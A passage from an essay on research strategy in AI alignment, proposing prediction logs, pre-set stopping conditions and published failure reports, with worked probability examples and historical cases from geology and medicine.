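How effort should be divided also depends on what other teams are working on. Anthropic's interpretability team now favours work that can help within 18 months, which may be right for that team. But if every team does the same, nobody will work on the slower agendas. One more researcher may then achieve more on a slow agenda than on a crowded short project, unless the slow agenda needs a minimum number of researchers to make progress.

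### Keeping a better record

Researchers could keep a prediction log to learn how good their judgement is. Each entry should give a dated event, its probability, the resources the forecast assumes, and the person who will judge the outcome. For example, a team might give a 20% chance that by the end of 2028 its tool will find the planted flaw in at least eight of ten test models, while a simple probe finds it in no more than five, assuming three people work on the tool throughout. The entry includes the probe because researchers have often mistaken beating a weak baseline for progress.

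If 20 researchers each record ten predictions a year, the group will have 200 after the first year. If 50 of those had a stated chance of 70%, the group could detect overconfidence of about 13 percentage points or more. Most of these predictions would be about experiments, so researchers should also record some about whether others will use their results and whether the results will hold for newer models. Keeping a log costs very little, which matters because Coefficient Giving announced in February 2026, in its *Request for Proposals*, that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund.

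Teams should also write down in advance what would make them stop. Suppose an agenda takes four years and has a 10% chance of success. After the first year, a test can identify 60% of the agendas that will fail, but it also wrongly rejects 10% of those that would succeed. Teams that drop the agendas it rejects spend an average of 2.35 years per agenda instead of four, and succeed 9% of the time instead of 10%. They therefore get about 50% more successes per year of work.

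A stopping condition is meant for one team, though, and the whole field should not abandon an agenda because of a single test. In the 1920s and 1930s, most geologists rejected continental drift because the forces it required seemed impossibly large. Kitcher thinks it was good for geology that a few, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory, which turned out to be largely right.

Publishing failures would give the field a base rate, which it lacks. Every team in the Alignment Project has to submit a final report, and UK AISI checks whether the project achieved the outcomes it agreed to. If UK AISI published all 60 assessments and later reported which projects had proved useful, researchers could estimate a success rate for alignment projects that a funder had chosen before anyone knew the results. If 20 of the 60 proved useful, the true rate for similar projects would probably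 be between about 22% and 46%.

Reports of failure should also explain how the work could have missed a real effect. Palmer, for example, used a stain unsuitable for detecting the spiral bacteria that cause ulcers. Two earlier researchers had warned about that kind of stain, and Palmer cited their paper.
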